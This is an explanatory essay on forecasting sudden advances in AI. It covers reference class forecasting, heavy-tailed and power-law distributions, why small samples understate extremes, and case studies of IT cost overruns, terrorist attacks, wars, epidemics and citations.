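# Forecasting large jumps in AI capability when base rates mislead

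## Base rates, heavy tails and what counts as a jump

A base rate is how often, or how strongly, an outcome occurred in similar past cases. Many forecasters start from one, which works well on most questions but can lead them badly wrong. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast progress in AI and other fields. Some were domain experts, and others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

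An unprecedented event can result from long-running, steady progress, so base rates are not necessarily to blame when forecasters miss it. To tell whether they are, we need to know what forecasting from base rates involves and for which quantities it fails.

### Reference class forecasting

The method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are the first kind of evidence, and the sales of other novels are the second. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on the first kind even when it is scanty and unreliable.

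Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes reference class forecasting in three steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar to the new one, then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally places the new case in that distribution.

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the last step with a numerical example. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books in its category average 4,000, and the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they convert the 80% into a skill score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast moves 60% of the way from the category average to the editor's estimate: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor with no skill should predict 4,000 for every book in the category.

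In 1977 they called this the "external approach". It is now usually called the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which is a forecast based on the particulars of the case. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed the inside view for over-optimistic plans. People now also use "outside view" for other things, as LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes, but in the narrow sense it means a forecast based on the outcomes of similar cases.

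The best-known illustration comes from a textbook on judgment that Kahneman's team was writing for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone on the team to write down how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. Fox had known this all along, yet had given an estimate similar to everyone else's. The team finished eight years later, and the schools never used the book. Kahneman calls it a fluke that the outside view (forecasting from how comparable projects went) was so accurate in this one case, and argues for it on general grounds.

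The case for using base rates is mostly arithmetic. A project finishes on time only if nothing serious goes wrong. A planner who considers each mishap separately will find each one unlikely, but twenty independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 64% chance that at least one occurs. Past projects already include delays from strikes, illnesses and bad weather, so a forecaster who uses them does not have to think of each possible mishap.

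The evidence for reference class forecasting is good, though some of it is indirect. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with the common planning methods on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used a text classifier to analyze the reasons forecasters gave for their answers to geopolitical questions in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. In four years of data from one project, the use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.32, more than any other measured trait of the writing. In a separate sample of 485 paid online workers, the correlation was 0.18. Both correlations are modest, and skilled forecasters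 may differ from the rest in many other ways.

Choosing the reference class is the weak point. A book could belong with others by the same author, with others on its topic, or with hardcover novels in general. A wide class provides plenty of data about cases that may not resemble the new one, while a narrow class provides fewer cases that are more likely to resemble it. Kahneman and Tversky advised using similar cases but left no rule for building a class, and *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) starts from that gap. For the Olympiad question, a forecaster could have used the record of AI systems at earlier Olympiads, which contained no golds, or the yearly gains of AI on mathematics tests, which were much more encouraging. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that some problems had no usable class, or barely one. Their examples, the demand for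 nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia, both concern the future of a technology.

They also anticipated an objection that matters more here. An expert might complain that the procedure pulls every forecast toward the average and so will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. They conceded this, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, and that in most situations the false alarms outweigh the benefit. Flyvbjerg likewise grants that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) puts such failures at "very few instances". This defence counts cases, so it works when missed cases matter about equally but fails when one outweighs all the others together.

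### Heavy tails

Counting cases is safe for a quantity like human height. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman calculates that the tallest man on record, at 272 cm, was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, at 57 cm. Wealth varies far more. In 2003 the richest American, Bill Gates, had a net worth of $46 billion. If he had moved to a city of a million people, its average wealth would have risen by about $46,000, whereas the tallest man on record would have raised its average height by less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

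Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions differ in how fast extreme values become rare. On a bell curve, which describes height fairly well, about 1 case in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, 1 in 740 more than three, and 1 in 32,000 more than four. Each additional standard deviation cuts the remaining probability by a larger factor than the last. In an exponential distribution, every step of the same size cuts it by the same factor. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, so a value already known to be far out has a better chance of lying a given distance further out.

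A power law is a heavy tail with an especially simple form. Above some minimum value x_min, the chance that an outcome X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^α

The number α (alpha) is the tail exponent, which determines how quickly the chance of larger values falls. Doubling x multiplies the chance of exceeding it by 1/2 when α is 1, by 1/4 when α is 2 and by 1/8 when α is 3. The lower the exponent, the more the extremes dominate the total. When α is 3, the mean is one and a half times the minimum, close to the median. When α is 1.1, the mean is eleven times the minimum while the median is still less than twice the minimum, so most values are far below the mean. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Any actual sample still has a finite average, but that average never settles as the sample grows, because a new extreme eventually pulls it upward. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or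 less, which makes error margins stated in standard deviations unreliable.

Real examples fall throughout this range. Newman's estimates of the exponent are 1.30 for the populations of US cities, 1.09 for the fortunes of the richest Americans and 0.83 for the intensity of solar flares. These are one less than the figures he reports, because he states exponents for the probability density rather than in the form above. If a power law with an exponent of 1.1 described the wealth of a whole country, the richest fifth would own about 86% of it. This is more an illustration than a measurement, since Newman fitted only fortunes above $600 million.

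Newman also lists book sales, with an exponent of 2.51, although he cautions that his figures for best-sellers span little more than a factor of ten. Book sales, the stock example of reference class forecasting, may therefore have a heavy tail. Kahneman and Tversky's formula for the range of likely sales assumes normal distributions (bell curves). That assumption does little harm for an ordinary novel, but it would badly mislead a publisher whose profits depend on one runaway success.

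The main alternative to a power law for a lopsided distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. A lognormal also has a heavy tail, but a less extreme one. Each time a value x doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls by a larger proportion than the time before, whereas under a power law that proportion stays the same. The lognormal's mean and variance are always finite. On a plot of the chance of exceeding x against x, with both axes logarithmic, a power law gives a straight line and a lognormal bends downward.

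The bend can be hard to see. Suppose a power law with an exponent of 1 and a lognormal both give a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 10 and a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding 100. The chance of exceeding 1,000 is then 1 in 1,000 under the power law and about 1 in 2,700 under the lognormal. For 10,000, it is 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 200,000. It would be hard to tell the two apart with a few hundred past cases, yet their probabilities for the most important event differ by a factor of 20. Research on software projects has run into this problem. An early study of 106 projects found a lognormal in their delays, while *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found a power law in the costs of 5,392. A distribution can also combine the two. In Reed's model of random growth, described in *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of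 Zipf's Law* (2015), the middle is roughly lognormal and the upper tail is a power law.

### Three kinds of sudden advance

Heavy tails can explain a surprise in AI only if gains vary greatly in size. A forecast that was too low does not show that they do, because at least three different things look like a sudden advance to someone who did not expect it.

A jump is a gain much larger than extending the earlier trend would predict for the same period. For example, if a machine's speed has doubled every year for a decade and then rises eightfold in one year, that is a jump. If the distribution of such gains has a heavy tail, a record of past years will often include none of the largest, and a forecast based on that record will be too low.

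Regular growth can surprise forecasters just as much if they fail to extend the trend. Something that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, but a forecaster who adds last year's absolute gain each year expects it to reach only 3.5 times its present size. Trend extrapolation corrects this error by fitting a line to past data, usually on a logarithmic scale, and continuing it.

Thresholds can make steady progress look like a jump. If the pass mark is 60, a student whose marks rise by four points a year can fail with 58 and pass the next year with 62. Someone who sees only the certificates sees nothing for years and then a success. Much of what the public notices about a technology follows this pattern, because a product becomes useful, or wins a prize, only above a certain level. Predicting when that will happen requires knowing both the trend in the underlying score and the threshold.

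The categories can overlap. A forecaster may miss a threshold because they failed to extend the trend toward it, and a jump may carry a system past a threshold it would otherwise have reached years later. A trend can also speed up without a jump in any single year, so that extending the old trend predicts too little progress. The distinction still matters because it determines what a forecaster should do differently. Allowing for rare, enormous gains helps with jumps, but it doesn't correct the mistake of treating a growing trend as flat. Forecasters therefore have to identify which kind of surprise occurred, whether in AI or an older technology.

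Whether the Olympiad gold counts as a jump can depend on the measure. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet scored a gold but that the baseline was already high, which fits progress crossing a threshold. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, suggests a steady exponential instead. It orders four mathematics tests by how long a problem takes top humans, from about 0.1 minutes to 1, 10 and then 100 for the Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google DeepMind also announced a gold at the same contest, which makes a lucky find at a single company a less likely explanation. But the tenfold steps are OpenAI's own framing, and they carry no dates, so they can't show whether the last step came on schedule or years early.

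## How a sample of past cases understates the extremes

When a distribution has a heavy tail, a sample of past cases often includes none of the largest ones, which makes its average too low. An invented example shows how large the error can be, because we know the true average.

### Fifty cases from a power law

Suppose outcomes follow a power law with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent α of 1.2, so that the chance of exceeding x is x^(−1.2). The median, which half of all cases exceed, is 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.8. The mean is α/(α − 1) = 1.2/0.2 = 6, and 88% of cases fall below it, since the chance of exceeding 6 is 6^(−1.2), or 12%.

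The extremes account for this gap. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give a formula for the share of the total that comes from the largest fraction q of cases:

share = q^((α − 1)/α)

For the top 1%, this is 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%. These are the cases larger than about 46.

If a forecaster has fifty past cases, the chance that none of them is in the top 1% is 0.99^50, or 61%. Samples without a top-1% case draw only on the other 99% of cases, which supply 53.6% of the total, so they average 6 × 0.536/0.99, or about 3.25. A forecaster with such a sample would put the mean at little more than half its true value of 6 and could not detect the mistake from the data.

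The other 39% of samples contain at least one case from the top 1%, and they average about 10.2. The average across all samples is 6, so the sample mean is unbiased, and a large crowd of forecasters with separate samples would be right on average. But each forecaster has only one sample, and more than four in five samples of fifty have a mean below 6. Most forecasters therefore err in the same direction, estimating too low, while a few estimate much too high.

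Common statistical habits can turn this into a true bias. A forecaster who finds one enormous case among fifty may discard it as an outlier or shrink it to the size of its neighbours. That removes the few high estimates that balanced the many low ones. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) objects to this practice unless the outlier is a recording error.

Some other measures are too low even on average. With an exponent of 1.1, the top 1% supply 65.8% of the total. When Taleb and Douady simulated this, the top 1% supplied an average of 40.5% in samples of 1,000 cases and 60.7% in samples of 100 million. A field can therefore seem to become more unequal as its data set grows, even when nothing about the field has changed.

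More data helps, but slowly. A sample of about 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 1%, but only a 3% chance of including one from the top 1 in 10,000, even though those cases account for 22% of the total. Taleb calculated how many observations it takes to make a sample mean as steady as the mean of 30 observations from a bell curve. The table lists those counts for one-sided distributions, beside the top 1%'s share of the total under a pure power law with the same tail exponent.

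| Tail exponent | Share of total from the top 1% | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 14% | 79 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 737 |
| 1.25 | 40% | 1.9 million |
| 1.125 | 60% | 186 trillion |

With a tail exponent of 1.75, the sample average is somewhat unreliable but still usable. At 1.25, it is nearly useless for any field with a few hundred cases. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so no number of observations is enough to estimate it. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that Monte Carlo simulation, which averages many random runs, also fails in this case.

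### The next record

Forecasters often treat the largest past case as the worst or best that could happen. If all the cases come independently from the same continuous distribution, the new case is as likely to be the largest as any of the n earlier ones, so it sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 2% after fifty cases. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) notes that the distribution affects the size of these records but not their frequency.

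Under a power law with exponent α, if the old record is M, the chance that a new record exceeds x times M is (xM)^(−α)/M^(−α), which is x^(−α). The ratio of the new record to the old one therefore has the same distribution as the original outcomes. With an exponent of 1.2, the median new record is 1.8 times the old one, and the mean is six times. If outcomes instead follow a bell curve and the record is four standard deviations above the mean, the cases that beat it are on average only about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean.

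The results in *Extremes and Records* (2019), a set of lecture notes on extreme values, imply that when outcomes follow a power law with tail exponent α, collecting ten times as many cases multiplies the expected scale of the largest one by 10^(1/α), or 6.8 when α is 1.2. When outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, collecting ten times as many cases only shrinks the typical gap between the largest one and 1 to a tenth of its former size.

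Taleb applies this to flood defences. An engineer who builds a levee to withstand the worst flood on record treats anything higher as impossible, even though that flood must itself have broken an earlier record. In the fifty-case example, the largest case has a median of about 36. When the record is 36, the true chance that a new case exceeds it is 1.4%, and the cases that do average about 213. They contribute 2.9 of the overall mean of 6, but a forecast that only resamples past cases gives them zero probability.

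The 1/(n + 1) rule applies only to a process that doesn't change over time. If a quantity rises every year, every year sets a record. For a growing technology, the rule could apply at most to the size of the yearly gains, and only if their distribution isn't changing too.

### Uncertainty about the distribution itself

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster knows the exponent α. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from the sample, and this estimate can partly correct for the missing extremes. Taleb recommends using it to calculate the mean as α/(α − 1) times the minimum. The many moderate cases show how fast the tail falls, and the formula extends that rate to extremes that nobody has seen yet.

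Fitting a power law to fifty cases gives an imprecise estimate of the mean. If the true exponent is 1.2, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.17. An estimate one standard error too high implies a mean of 3.7, and one equally far too low implies a mean of 34. With 1,000 cases, the corresponding range is 5.2 to 7.2, which is narrow enough to be useful. At either sample size, the method depends on the power law continuing beyond the data, and a lognormal may fit the same cases about as well.

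Uncertainty about the exponent raises the expected outcome, because lowering α increases the mean more than raising α by the same amount reduces it. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, the mean is equally likely to be 11 or 4.3. The average of those is 7.7, compared with a mean of 6 if α were known to be 1.2. Any chance, however small, that α is 1 or less makes the expected outcome infinite.

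A small sample can also understate the extremes when the data come from a thin-tailed distribution. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but the forecaster has to estimate its width from ten observations. The right prediction averages over all the bell curves that could have produced those ten. The wide ones contribute almost all the probability of extreme outcomes, and the result is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails.

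With ten observations, the chance of an outcome more than four times the estimated spread above the centre is about 1 in 640, compared with 1 in 32,000 for a bell curve of known width. At six times the spread, it is about 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a billion. More observations bring the two curves together near the centre, but with any finite number, the forecast's far tail still follows a power law. A forecast that accounts for uncertainty about the spread can therefore be heavy-tailed even if the outcomes themselves are thin-tailed.

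### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman built an argument about climate policy on this result. The model in Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, has two periods, the present and a time roughly two centuries ahead. Present consumption is 1. Future consumption, after climate damage, is C = e^Y, where the growth Y is uncertain. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less, so the model values it at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. The amount that society should give up now to secure one more unit in the future is

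E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where E stands for the expected value and β discounts the future. If Y follows a bell curve of known width, this amount is finite. If society has to learn the width from limited data, Y follows a Student-t distribution and the amount is infinite. As Y falls toward disaster, its probability shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The product of the two grows without limit.

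Weitzman avoided a literally infinite result by adding a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He tied the floor to the price that society puts on avoiding its own destruction. With η at 2, the floor is 1% of present consumption if that price is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. His dismal theorem is that E[M] rises without limit as the price does, however large the (finite) number of observations. Society therefore can't learn enough about extreme disasters from experience alone to make the answer independent of the floor.

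William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed his objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and no society behaves that way. The theorem also requires a very heavy tail, but Nordhaus argued that evidence from ancient ice limits the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C. The exponents he fitted to past economic collapses also looked too high for the theorem to apply.

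Another objection is that the theorem doesn't compare policies, and an infinite expected loss need not affect which one is best. For example, if no available policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their probability would not affect what governments should do.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted some of the criticisms of the first paper but kept its main point. Capping losses or trimming the tail removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on where the cap is set or how much of the tail remains, and nobody has good evidence about either.

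Both are right about part of the problem, as a simple power law shows. If the exponent is 0.8 and any outcome above a cap counts as equal to the cap, the mean is finite, as Nordhaus's argument requires, but it rises from 16 with a cap of 1,000 to 75 with a cap of a million. With an exponent of 1.2, the same change raises the mean only from 4.7 to 5.7. Nordhaus calls a problem strongly tail-dominated if the answer never settles as one includes rarer events, and weakly tail-dominated if it settles but the tail still matters a great deal. He makes a good case that climate change is not strongly tail-dominated, but even weak dominance is enough to make a forecast based on a short list of past cases badly wrong.

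Part of Weitzman's argument applies to gains as well as disasters. If the logarithm of a gain follows a bell curve whose width has to be estimated, the same calculation with the sign reversed gives an infinite expected gain. Physical and economic limits will cap any real gain, so the expected value depends on where the forecaster thinks those limits lie.

### The case against single-number forecasts

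Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) conclude in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that forecasters should not predict such variables with a single number. They wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, in reply to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues, who had argued that forecasting of the disease had failed. Taleb and his coauthors thought the forecasters and the critics had made the same mistake, because a single outcome is very weak evidence about a forecast of a heavy-tailed mean.

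Under the power law with an exponent of 1.2, for example, a forecaster who correctly gives the mean as 6 will see a smaller outcome 88% of the time. Another who says 2 will usually look more accurate until a case of several hundred occurs. Taleb and colleagues treat variables with an exponent of 1 or less as impossible to forecast, and as a cautious rule of thumb they extend this to exponents up to 2.5.

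Exponential growth can also produce heavy-tailed variables. Suppose a quantity multiplies by e^r over some period, and its logarithmic growth r follows an exponential distribution with mean m. The chance that the quantity multiplies by more than x is then x^(−1/m). This is a power law with exponent 1/m, although r itself has no heavy tail.

The same effect occurs, to a lesser degree, when the uncertainty is milder. Suppose a forecaster thinks eight, ten and twelve doublings are equally likely. The possible multiples are 256, 1,024 and 4,096, and their average is 1,792, well above the middle one. Anyone who extrapolates an exponential trend faces this asymmetry, even if the trend never jumps.

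Forecasters can still estimate the exponent, or the chance that an outcome will exceed a given level. Taleb and colleagues warn that knowing this chance is not enough for decisions, since it leaves out how far beyond the level an outcome might go. Under the power law above, 1% of cases exceed 46, and those cases average about 280. A thin-tailed quantity could have the same 1% chance of exceeding 46 and hardly ever reach 60. Grading forecasts of the whole tail is harder than grading yes-or-no answers. Taleb and colleagues quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who agreed that point forecasts were nearly useless here but added that forecasting whole distributions was very hard.

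Their rejection of single numbers is too sweeping. It applies to the mean and anything else that depends on the extremes, but not to the median. Fifty cases from the same power law estimate the median quite well, at 1.8 with a standard error of about 0.2.

### When base rates are safe

Even in a heavy-tailed field, a base rate is reliable for predicting the typical case, such as how an ordinary novel sells. Forecasters go wrong when they use the same figure to predict a total, such as a publisher's income.

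Base rates are also safe for outcomes with a firm, nearby bound. The share of textbook teams that never finish, which Fox put at about 40%, must lie between 0 and 100%, and a sample of fifty past teams would estimate it to within about seven percentage points either way. A distant bound helps much less. No fortune can exceed the world's total wealth, but knowing that hardly helps to estimate the average fortune from a small sample.

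Where outcomes have no useful bound, a high exponent can also limit the error from missing extreme cases. With an exponent of 3, the top 1% of cases supply less than 5% of the total, so a sample that misses them is only slightly wrong. With lower exponents, the forecaster needs many more cases, often more than exist. Flyvbjerg and colleagues gathered data on thousands of software projects because they judged earlier samples too small to show the distribution of cost overruns.

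None of this helps if the process that produces the cases has changed. Taleb and colleagues note that the intervals between past pandemics are a poor guide to present risk, because people now travel far more. A larger sample can make the estimate worse if the extra cases come from an older period with different conditions.

The exponent is the hardest condition to check, because one enormous outcome can show that a tail is heavy, but a long run of ordinary outcomes can't show that it is thin. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of Argentina's stock market, where the one-day fall on 12 August 2019 revealed a much heavier tail than all the earlier data had suggested. A forecaster who has only a short record with no extreme outcomes therefore has to judge the tail partly from related fields with longer records, and from how the process produces its outcomes.

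## What software projects, wars, epidemics and other power-law fields show

Some fields have long enough records to show what a forecast based on ordinary cases misses. In most of the fields studied, the extremes are losses, such as budget overruns or deaths, but in scientific citations they are gains.

### Cost overruns in IT projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 4,677 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a job to customize a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. One $8.7 billion project accounted for about 15% of all the money spent.

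Earlier studies had given managers a lower base rate for cost overruns. None of the studies tabulated by Flyvbjerg and colleagues covered more than 170 projects. Three samples of 89, 155 and 72 projects had average overruns of 10%, 25% and 67%, compared with 80% in the large sample. Smaller samples are more likely to miss extreme overruns, but this may not explain the whole gap, since the studies also covered different companies and periods.

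Among IT projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns fit a power law with a tail exponent α of 1.3. (The published figure, 2.3, is the exponent of the probability density.) Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly conclude that such a power law has a finite mean and an infinite variance. They then refit the tail from many starting points. α falls below 1 for any starting point between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate, and they infer that "the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist".

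That doesn't follow, because a power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite mean only if the same exponent holds for arbitrarily large values, and the paper's own estimates of α are no longer below 1 when the tail starts above 18.8. A footnote also implies that infinite variance rules out a finite average, which is wrong when α is between 1 and 2. The data support a weaker claim, that the average may well exist but can't be estimated precisely from a few thousand projects.

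Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the extremes to links between the components of an IT system. A fault in one component forces changes in those that depend on it, which force changes in others. They compare this to a forest fire, where lightning strikes one clump of trees and the damage depends on how many other clumps are connected to it.

To test the idea, they simulated a project with 300 components that cost one unit each. About half of the components had no links, while one was linked to 75 others and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran by between 0.1 and 280 units, and the same overrun spread to every component linked to it, directly or indirectly. The initial overrun was equally likely to be any size in that range, yet the total costs had a heavy tail with an exponent of about 1.5.

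The simulation shows that cascades can produce very uneven costs, but not that they caused the real overruns. Its range of overruns came from the real data, and its designers built in the two highly connected components. The simulated totals also fit a power law rather poorly, with a p-value of 0.07, meaning that true power-law data would fit this badly only 7% of the time. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) devised the fitting method that Flyvbjerg and colleagues used, and they reject a power law unless the p-value exceeds 0.1.

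Flyvbjerg calls the practical consequence "regression to the tail". An even larger extreme eventually follows the largest so far and pulls the average up, whereas in regression to the mean a more ordinary result tends to follow an extreme one. The next project after a disaster will still most likely be ordinary, since the median project meets its budget. But with an exponent of 1.3, a new record is on average more than four times the old one.

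### The attacks of 11 September 2001

A database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 records 2,749 deaths from the September 11 attacks in New York and about 500 from the next largest attack. A forecaster in 2000 who relied only on past frequency would have put the chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 at zero.

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack as deadly as the 2001 attacks on New York had been. They removed the New York attacks from the data and drew random samples of the remaining ones, with replacement. They then fitted a tail to each sample and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the whole period would kill 2,749 people or more. A power law with an exponent of about 1.4 gave an average chance of 30% over 10,000 samples. When they also let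 the starting point of the tail vary, the chance was 35%, with a 90% confidence interval of 18% to 67%. Distributions whose tails fall faster than a power law's gave lower chances, 11% for a lognormal and 19% for a stretched exponential.

Small attacks are a poor guide to large ones. A power law with an exponent of 1.4, applied to every attack that killed at least one person, implies that 4.0% of attacks kill ten or more, but the true share was 7.5%. That model gives an 18% chance of an attack as large as the one in New York. Applying the same exponent only to the 994 attacks that killed ten or more people gives 32%.

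Clauset and Woodard made this estimate after the attack and chose the size to test with the event already known. Their result shows that the attack was not an outlier in the historical record, but not that anyone could have forecast it. Still, older data pointed to the risk. Attacks before 1998, which were mostly international, had an exponent of only 0.92, and a fit to those alone gives a 48% chance of an attack at least that large.

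Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. If the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they put the chance at 19–46%, depending on the tail model. With 400 attacks a year it was 4–12%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. The number of attacks therefore mattered at least as much as the shape of the tail. Yearly deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so even a perfect model of the tail would have left the forecast very uncertain.

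### Wars and the long peace

War deaths appear to have an even heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They estimated an exponent of about 0.67, which would make the mean infinite. But no war can kill more people than are alive, so they stretched the scale before fitting the tail:

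z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Here y is the number of deaths, L is the smallest death toll included and H is the world population, 7.2 billion in 2015. For most wars, z is almost the same as y. If a war killed 10 million people, z would be about 10.007 million. If it killed half of humanity, z would be about 5 billion instead of 3.6 billion, and as y approaches H, z goes to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fitted an unbounded power law to z and then converted the result back, which gives a finite average that they call the shadow mean. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) proposes the same method for other quantities with a distant upper limit.

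For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the sample average was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. The shadow mean was 1.9 to 2.9 times the sample average, depending on the size of the smallest conflict included. A later version of the analysis, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the true mean at three or more times the sample mean. Historical death tolls are very uncertain, and estimates for China's An Lushan rebellion range from 8 to 36 million. But the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials in which Cirillo and Taleb resampled the data or removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts.

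Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether war is declining. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have argued that it is, partly because of the "long peace" since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb found that wars with at least 5 million deaths started 93 years apart on average. If such wars start at random at that rate, a 60-year period has about an even chance of containing none.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes a more direct test, first published in 2018. It uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law with an exponent of 0.53. A war counts as large if it is in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939 but only five from 1940 to 2003.

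Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the year in which each war began and drawing its size at random from the whole record. In 62% of these histories, at least one period of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars. The long peace since the Second World War would therefore not be unusual even if nothing about war had changed. The post-war rate of large wars would have to continue for about another century before chance became an unlikely explanation.

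The same record shows how badly a quiet period can mislead. There were nine large wars in the 91 years before 1914, about one per decade. A forecaster in 1913 who used that rate would have expected two or three more by the end of 1939, but there were ten, including both world wars.

Clauset's test can't show that the risk is unchanged because, as Clauset acknowledges, 95 wars are enough to detect only a dramatic shift. The simulation also keeps the historical dates, so it mainly tests whether wars became smaller, not whether they became rarer. A separate test found the dates consistent with a constant rate. Studies that search for a break in the record have reached different answers. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several that found a possible break around 1950 or 1965. A forecaster should therefore give some weight both to a real decline and to a lucky run.

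### Epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the shadow-mean method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The fitted exponent was about 0.62, and allowing for the unobserved tail raised the average to 7 million. Only about 25 epidemics were large enough to use in the fit, so the estimate is rough.

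*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) argues that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, explains the same data. The lognormal fitted all 72 epidemics well, whereas a power law was competitive with it only for the 21 largest. The power law's fitted exponent also rose as Corral raised the starting point of the tail, as it would if the data were lognormal. When Corral generated 72 artificial epidemics from the lognormal, they passed the graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence for an infinite mean.

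Corral may well be right about the shape of the distribution, but a forecaster who accepts the lognormal, with its finite mean, has even more reason to distrust the average of past epidemics. The parameters Corral reports imply an average of about 25 million deaths. More than half of that comes from impossible epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. Counting those as killing everyone lowers the average to about 14 million, which is still nearly three times the sample average and twice Cirillo and Taleb's corrected figure.

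### Scientific citations

The same pattern appears in gains, such as citations to scientific papers. Clauset and colleagues analyzed the citations that 415,229 papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997. The average was 16 and the maximum was 8,904. Above 160 citations, the counts fit a power law with an exponent of 2.16. Under that fit, the expected number of papers with at least 8,904 citations in a set this large is about 0.6, so the maximum is roughly what the rest of the tail would suggest.

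Base rates work much better for paper citations than for wars. The 0.8% of papers with at least 160 citations received about 15% of all citations. A random sample of fifty papers has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them, but samples without them still average nearly 14 citations per paper, not far below the true average of 16. The base rate is adequate for predicting the total impact of a large group of papers, but almost useless for predicting how many citations the most-cited one will receive.

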